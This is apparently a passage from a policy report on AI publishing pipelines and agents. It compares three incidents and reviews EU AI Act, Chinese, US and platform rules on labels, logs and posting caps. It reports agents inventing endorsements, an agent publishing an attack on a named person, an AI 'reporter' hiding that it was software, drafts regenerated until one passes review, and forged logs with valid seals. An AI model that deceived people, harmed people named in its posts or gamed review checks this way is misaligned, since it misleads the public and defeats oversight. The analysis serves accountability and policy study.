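The site had no bylines, named editors or stated owner, and Johnston's account of its review records identifies no person who resolved the problems or published the articles. Johnston had to infer ownership from other evidence, most of which pointed to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm. Only four posts on X had linked to the site, and the firm's president, Patrick Hynes, had written or shared two of them. One article quoted Hynes as a source. Several others matched the interests of Novus clients. The internal source list for one of these included "PhRMA statements", although the article quoted nobody from PhRMA, a drug industry group on the Novus client list. A source log can be useful in such cases, because a reader of the article alone would not have known about the material.

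This evidence is circumstantial, and Johnston's article includes no comment from Hynes or Novus. Novus's client list includes Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. Leading the Future is a political fundraising group that opposes state regulation of AI and has support from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Johnston suggested that the group might be using the site to promote its agenda.

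Leading the Future replied that it had not known about the site before the article. In the statement quoted in Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, it said that a third-party vendor appeared to have used the site and that it had ended the vendor's engagement. The reply supports some link through a vendor, but not Johnston's suggestion that Leading the Future knowingly used the site.

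The connection to OpenAI is weaker still. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published in June 2026, states that the company doesn't direct Leading the Future or have visibility into its operations, and that Brockman's support was personal. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputes how separate they are and quotes the head of an affiliated group describing OpenAI as one of four funders. Leading the Future and OpenAI both denied that the company had provided funding. None of this establishes that OpenAI knew about the news site.

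If the logs had recorded the real name of the person who approved each article, much of this investigation would have been unnecessary. An operator who wants to stay anonymous has good reason to leave that field out, so the omission may have been deliberate.

A rate limit would have made almost no difference, because the site published only 94 articles in 116 days, or about 0.8 a day. Blocking every article marked "needs_revision" would have held back 42 of them at first, but an operator in a hurry could have kept pressing the dashboard's "Regenerate" button until a draft passed. The other 52 articles would have been published anyway. Even with accurate quotes and good style, readers wouldn't have known who was behind the site, and interviewees wouldn't have known that they were talking to software.

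Publicity seems to have been more effective than any of the site's own controls. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) found in August that the site was still online but had published nothing new since Johnston's investigation. The site had offered its articles free to other publishers, so copies may exist elsewhere.

### Comparing the cases

Reported incidents are a selected sample, and these three became public partly because outsiders had unusually good evidence. AI Village publishes its transcripts, MJ Rathbun worked in public on GitHub, and Acutus exposed its own database. An operator who keeps no public records may cause the same trouble without anyone working out how. These three cases probably make useful logs look more common than they are.

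Who is affected also matters. Hejlsberg and van Rossum apparently received the same kind of email as Pike on the same morning, but it was Pike's anger that made the news. Shambaugh already knew how OpenClaw agents worked and had time to investigate one. Most targets of an automated attack would have neither the knowledge nor the time.

Evidence can also disappear before anyone examines it. Straight Arrow's *Cluster of AI news sites suddenly go dark* describes 21 websites that went offline the evening after the outlet contacted their creator, Anton Lucanus. Lucanus said they were part of a project "abandoned a while back" and that some had been missed and were still live. One had published an article about a New York election candidate on the first day of early voting, with a picture that didn't look like the candidate. If Lucanus's explanation is right, a publishing permission that expired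 unless the operator renewed it might have stopped the forgotten sites, while a daily cap would have let them continue indefinitely.

The sample also leaves out successful limits, because the press usually doesn't report on a faulty pipeline that a cap held to a few dull posts. Three failures that a cap wouldn't have prevented are therefore poor evidence that caps rarely help.

The table's rows on caps and other controls are judgements, because nobody can rerun these events with different controls. For example, an agent that couldn't send email might have found another way to contact people, and an operator who ignored one warning might have ignored a second.

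| | AI Village | MJ Rathbun | The Wire by Acutus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went out | About 300 attempted emails in two weeks, then thank-you notes at Christmas | One attack, with a follow-up post and an apology | 94 articles and an unknown number of interview requests |
| How people noticed | The project examined its agents' emails; Pike complained publicly | Shambaugh learned of it the same day | Calvin found an email suspicious after more than three months |
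| Records available | Public transcripts and Pike's copy | GitHub activity, but no operator messages or file history | Exposed review records, but no names |
| Effect of a cap of ten items a day | Little, if applied to each agent | None | Probably none |
| Control more likely to help | Approval for first messages to strangers; a breaker for failed deliveries | Careful review of posts that name private people | A block on articles that failed review |
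| Still uncertain | Why the agents invented endorsements | Whether the operator ordered the attack, and who wrote the combative instructions | Who ran the site and who knew about it |

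## What laws, standards and company rules require

As of December 2026, EU law requires many operators of AI systems that publish without human review to tell readers that a machine wrote the text. The EU's AI Act doesn't require most of these operators to keep a log, and it doesn't limit how much they publish.

The EU's AI Act divides its duties between *providers*, who develop an AI system and supply it under their own name, and *deployers*, who use one under their own authority. The operator of a publishing pipeline is normally its deployer. An operator who builds the pipeline in-house can also be its provider, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

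The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed several of the Act's dates in July 2026. The table gives the current dates.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI system (Article 50(1)) | Provider | August 2, 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content (Article 50(2)) | Provider | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
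| Label AI-generated text on matters of public interest (Article 50(4)) | Deployer | August 2, 2026 |
| Record events and keep the logs, for uses on the Act's high-risk list (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | December 2, 2027 |
| Record events and keep the logs, for high-risk AI in products such as lifts and medical devices | Provider and deployer | August 2, 2028 |

The logging duties were originally due in August 2026. The legislators postponed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready.

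### Logs for high-risk systems

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The records must help people notice risks and major changes, and monitor the system once it is in use.

Article 12 lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those systems have to record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance notes, wrongly gives nearly the same list as a minimum for every high-risk system. For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events to log to serve the law's purposes. Article 12 doesn't mention prompt versions, approvals or the address of a published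 item, and it doesn't require a hash chain or a second writer.

*Auditable Agents* shows that a log without an approval field can't show whether anyone approved a post. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI systems work together, ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough to comply with Article 12, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or from oversight that nobody exercised. Regulators may or may not accept this reading.

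Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, so a company that sells software for customers to run on their own machines may have none to keep. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, according to BAUER GROUP. The investigation of The Wire by Acutus began less than four months after the site's first article, so six months of logs would have covered it. A six-month minimum wouldn't help someone who discovers a false claim about themselves a year after publication.

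### Would a publishing pipeline count as high-risk?

An ordinary publishing pipeline would not count as high-risk. The high-risk list covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, and a blog about council meetings doesn't fit any of them.

The closest high-risk category is AI intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis of the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, says the system must be directed at influencing voters and people must be directly exposed to its output. The influence doesn't have to succeed, and it doesn't matter whether a party, an agency or an advocacy group runs the system. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

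The draft excludes systems that could influence voters only incidentally, so a news pipeline that sometimes covers candidates would probably fall outside this category. A pipeline built to persuade people to vote for a candidate would meet the first condition.

The second condition is harder to apply. The draft excludes tools that generate campaign material, apparently because campaign staff review the material before voters see it. Removing that review could therefore turn an exempt writing tool into a high-risk system, though the draft doesn't discuss that case.

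Acutus contacted Nathan Calvin about an AI bill in Tennessee. Even in the EU, an article meant to sway opinion on a bill would not by itself be an attempt to influence an election or referendum.

The logging duty also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. An election pipeline launched in November 2027 could therefore run indefinitely without the required logs. Before the legislators adopted the postponement, critics quoted in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) warned that it would encourage companies to launch risky systems early. Few pipelines would stay exempt for long if replacing the model counted as a significant change, but it isn't clear whether it would.

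The July amendment also lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order some companies to keep data it needs to check compliance, though an order can't recover prompts that nobody saved. This power mainly covers companies that supply both an AI system and the general-purpose model it runs on, as well as AI built into very large platforms and search engines. It wouldn't cover an independent blogger who pays for access to someone else's model.

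### The duty to label AI-generated text

The labelling duty in Article 50(4) covers far more pipelines. It applies when a deployer publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on a matter of public interest.

The European Commission interprets each part of this test broadly. Text is published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, even behind a paywall. It informs the public if it conveys knowledge, opinions or facts. Matters of public interest include politics, health, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that the public may debate. Local matters count too. The Commission's examples include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, so a post such as story 4812, which draws on council minutes, would need a label.

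Fantasy novels and ordinary product descriptions don't need one. The pages of roofing contractors and dog-walking services, which account for much of the recent growth in AI text, may therefore be exempt too, unless they make claims about matters such as health or safety.

A deployer must meet two conditions to use the exception for human review. First, someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text, or a responsible editor must exercise real control over it. Second, a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility for the publication, and the Commission expects their name or function and contact details to be easy to find.

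A human review must at least include checking facts. A spelling check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system doesn't count. The Commission gives the example of a website that posts AI-generated articles on EU policy without deliberate human review. An unattended pipeline does the same, so it can't use the exception, however good its automatic checks are.

If an editor properly reviews only ten of the day's 100 posts, the other 90 still need labels. Acutus would probably have failed both conditions because its reviews were hurried and it had no named editor.

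The exception also no longer applies if an AI system makes a substantive change after the review. Comparing the fingerprints of the approved and published texts would reveal it.

Article 50 doesn't explicitly require a log, but it gives some operators a reason to keep one. The Commission expects operators who haven't signed its code of practice on AI-generated content to show regulators how they comply. Operators who label every post can point to the labels. Good records therefore matter mostly to operators who omit labels because an editor reviewed the posts, since they need evidence of those reviews.

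### Agents, hobbyists and foreign sites

Article 50(4) wouldn't cover private emails like the ones AI Village's agents sent, because they aren't published text, but Article 50(1) might. The European Commission reads that provision as requiring providers to design agents that disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. If Acutus's "Michael Chen" wrote to people in the EU today, the software would have to reveal that it wasn't a human reporter and name the person or company behind it. With that second disclosure, Johnston would not have had to infer as much from code and client lists.

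People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes don't have a deployer's labelling duty. The Commission's examples include someone who posts deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity. The exemption doesn't cover someone who regularly earns money from a blog. The operator of MJ Rathbun, who described the agent as a social experiment, might well have been exempt even in the EU.

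Operators outside the EU are covered if they foresee that people in the EU will see the output. Platforms that only distribute other people's content aren't deployers, so Article 50(4) doesn't require them to label it. The Commission encourages them to preserve existing labels.

The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A one-person company with a turnover of €50,000 therefore risks at most €1,500. That may persuade an honest operator to add a line of text to each page, but it's a small risk for an operator who doesn't expect to be found.

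The labelling rule would apply to nearly all unattended publishing, although The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* suggests that it may have little practical effect overall because it seems to cover only text that no person has reviewed. A more serious weakness is that people who use AI to impersonate or defraud others are the least likely to label its output, as the law firm Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) points out. A label also doesn't show whether the text is true.

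### China's labels and logs

China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have applied since September 1, 2025. Services that generate text for the public must put a label in the file's metadata and, in specified cases, add a visible one. People who post AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms must check the metadata and tell readers whether an item is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content.

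The EU has no general equivalent of China's duties for platforms. The Chinese rules also lack the EU's exception for text that a person has reviewed, so a Chinese operator must declare AI text even if an editor has checked it.

The measures include a narrow logging duty for AI services that provide content without a visible label at a user's request. A service may do this if its contract makes the user responsible for labelling, but it must then keep logs, including information about who received the content, for at least six months. These logs could help investigators trace an unlabelled article to a customer, but not determine which sources the pipeline used or whether anyone approved the article.

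China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. These logs cover network operations and security incidents, so they may show that a connection took place but not what an agent wrote.

### Does any law set a maximum?

None of these EU or Chinese rules limits how many items a pipeline may publish, and neither does California's bot law, in force since 2019. That law prohibits using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

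The closest thing to a numerical limit may be the criminal provision on fraudulent email in the US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003. It covers practices such as falsifying the origin of commercial messages, and it applies only to someone who sends more than 100 in 24 hours, 1,000 in 30 days or 10,000 in a year. Sending more than 2,500 in a day can increase the maximum sentence.

These thresholds determine when a deceptive practice becomes a particular crime. They apply equally to people and programs, and don't limit honest email. AI Village's 300 attempted emails in two weeks, about 21 a day, would probably have stayed below the thresholds even if the other parts of the offence had applied.

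A general legal cap on publication would be hard to set well. A limit of 100 items a day would stop a weather service from posting accurate forecasts for 500 towns, while a site like Acutus could keep publishing less than one article a day. Platforms can set different limits for different accounts and change them within days, which legislators can't.

### Guidance that isn't binding

Researchers, AI companies and government institutes from 13 countries contributed to a set of research priorities and agent guidelines after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The guidelines, which are not legally binding, name auditability as one of ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Two others are also relevant here, because an investigator needs to know whose agent acted (traceable identity) and an operator needs to be able to stop it (interruptibility). The contributors note that some principles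 are much easier to put into practice than others, and that no single party can make agents trustworthy.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control what they are allowed to do. The paper sets no requirements. For a future project, NIST asked for comments on how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to connect an agent's action to the person who authorised it.

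Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace an agent's action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and challenge it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been developing a standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. It was still a draft in late 2025, when the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. A finished standard could give providers the list of events that Article 12 leaves out. It would be voluntary unless a law or contract required it, and an operator could follow it and still record false approvals.

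### What model providers ask of their customers

Anthropic and OpenAI both have written rules on how customers use their models, and Anthropic's have been stricter about journalism. Its Usage Policy of September 2025 classed professional journalism as a high-risk use. Customers had to have a qualified professional review the content before publication and had to disclose that AI was involved. A news site that published Claude's articles without human review would have broken the policy even if every article was accurate and labelled.

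OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited spam and required human review when AI automated high-stakes decisions in listed areas such as medicine, credit and employment. The list did not include journalism. OpenAI's 2022 Sharing and Publication Policy asked people who shared the model's output on social media to check each item by hand and make its AI origin unmistakable.

Providers rely on customers to follow the review rules, because a provider usually can't tell whether anyone reads the output. A site that publishes 500 articles a day would look more suspicious than one that publishes two, but a high volume of requests doesn't prove that nobody reads the results.

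Neither company's usage policy set a maximum number of publications. Both companies limit requests to their models, but these limits, like GitHub's spending caps, are only loosely related to the number of articles published.

Providers may also delete their own records before anyone needs them. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept its API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. A complaint made in the first week could lead to a useful request for those logs. But Calvin forwarded the suspicious email from Acutus more than three months after the site opened, when a 30-day log of its first articles would already have been deleted.

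### What social platforms limit

In 2025, X published an unusually specific limit of 2,400 posts a day per account, with smaller limits for each half hour. That averages one post every 36 seconds, far too fast for anyone to check each one carefully. X also required developers to get its approval before running a bot that posted AI-written replies. As on Wikipedia, the approval requirement could restrict a bot much more than the numerical limit did.

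Meta's spam rules for Facebook prohibited posting at very high frequencies, whether by hand or automatically, but didn't give a number. Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for spammers to stay just below it, but also for honest operators to know what limit to set for their pipelines.

Meta required people to label realistic AI-generated video and audio, but not text. An operator could therefore publish AI-generated text without human review and comply with that rule without telling readers that AI wrote it. In the EU, the operator would still have to follow Article 50(4) of the AI Act from August 2026.

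Both companies keep records of posts and accounts for their own purposes, but their posting rules didn't require operators to keep the prompts, sources or approvals behind a post.

### Promises, defaults and enforced controls

The word "requires" covers rules of very different strength, depending on who can set them aside.

| Type of rule | Example | What it takes to get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | A customer agrees to have a professional review news articles | The customer doesn't do it |
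| Default setting | GitHub allows an agent to create one issue per run | The operator changes the setting |
| Enforced control | X refuses posts above an account's daily limit | The operator opens another account |

Laws initially rely on operators to comply. An operator can publish an unlabelled article in breach of Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, and no software will stop it. A regulator can punish the breach later, but only after finding the article, establishing that an AI system produced it and identifying the operator.

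A default can have more effect than a strict written rule, because many people never change the default settings. But Frase, which requires human approval by default, suggests switching it off after five good drafts, so the protection may last only a few days. An enforced control works even when the operator is careless, but it covers only what the software can count or check, so X can enforce a posting limit much more easily than Anthropic can enforce careful reading.

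### Should logs be mandatory?

The argument for requiring logs by law is that a log mostly helps other people, such as someone defamed in a post, while the operator pays for it and may be harmed by what it reveals. Voluntary logging will therefore tend to be weakest in the cases where investigators most need it. Acutus's review records had no names, and MJ Rathbun's operator released no message history.

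The EU already lets people complain to regulators about breaches of the AI Act, but a complainant can see only the published page. If the law required a record of who approved each article, a regulator could ask for that record. A small blog could store and anchor such records for very little money.

Besides paying for storage, someone has to choose the fields, protect the records, delete personal data on time and answer requests. A newspaper can give this work to its lawyers and engineers, but a person who runs a small local news site has to do it all. The European Parliament and Council acknowledged that complying with the AI Act had proved more burdensome than expected, and extended some of the Act's relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones. A narrower duty could reduce the burden, for example by applying only to operators above a certain volume and requiring just the text, time,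 address, model and responsible person.

The risk of surveillance is a harder objection to answer. A government that can demand complete logs could use them to identify a critic's sources. Even China's narrow duty creates a record of people who asked for unlabelled text. Encryption and redaction reduce the risk from thieves, but they don't help if the law lets officials demand the key. A duty to log only published items would expose much less, but it would omit the refused drafts that can show an agent trying to get around a check.

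A duty on model providers would miss operators who run openly available models themselves, and it would record only part of the activity of those who switch providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. The duty would therefore have to fall on operators, and regulators would first have to find them. Honest operators would then bear most of the burden, a problem Jones Walker also sees with labels.

A duty to keep a log also doesn't guarantee that the log is true. The *Hearsay* experiments produced false logs with valid seals. A law that relied on the operator's own log would make the operator's account of events easier to obtain, but a dishonest operator could prepare a false account in advance. If large platforms had to preserve posts, edits and account details for a fixed period, investigators could check the operator's log against those records. This requirement wouldn't cover content farms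 that own their sites, and it would increase the data that platforms hold about everyone else.
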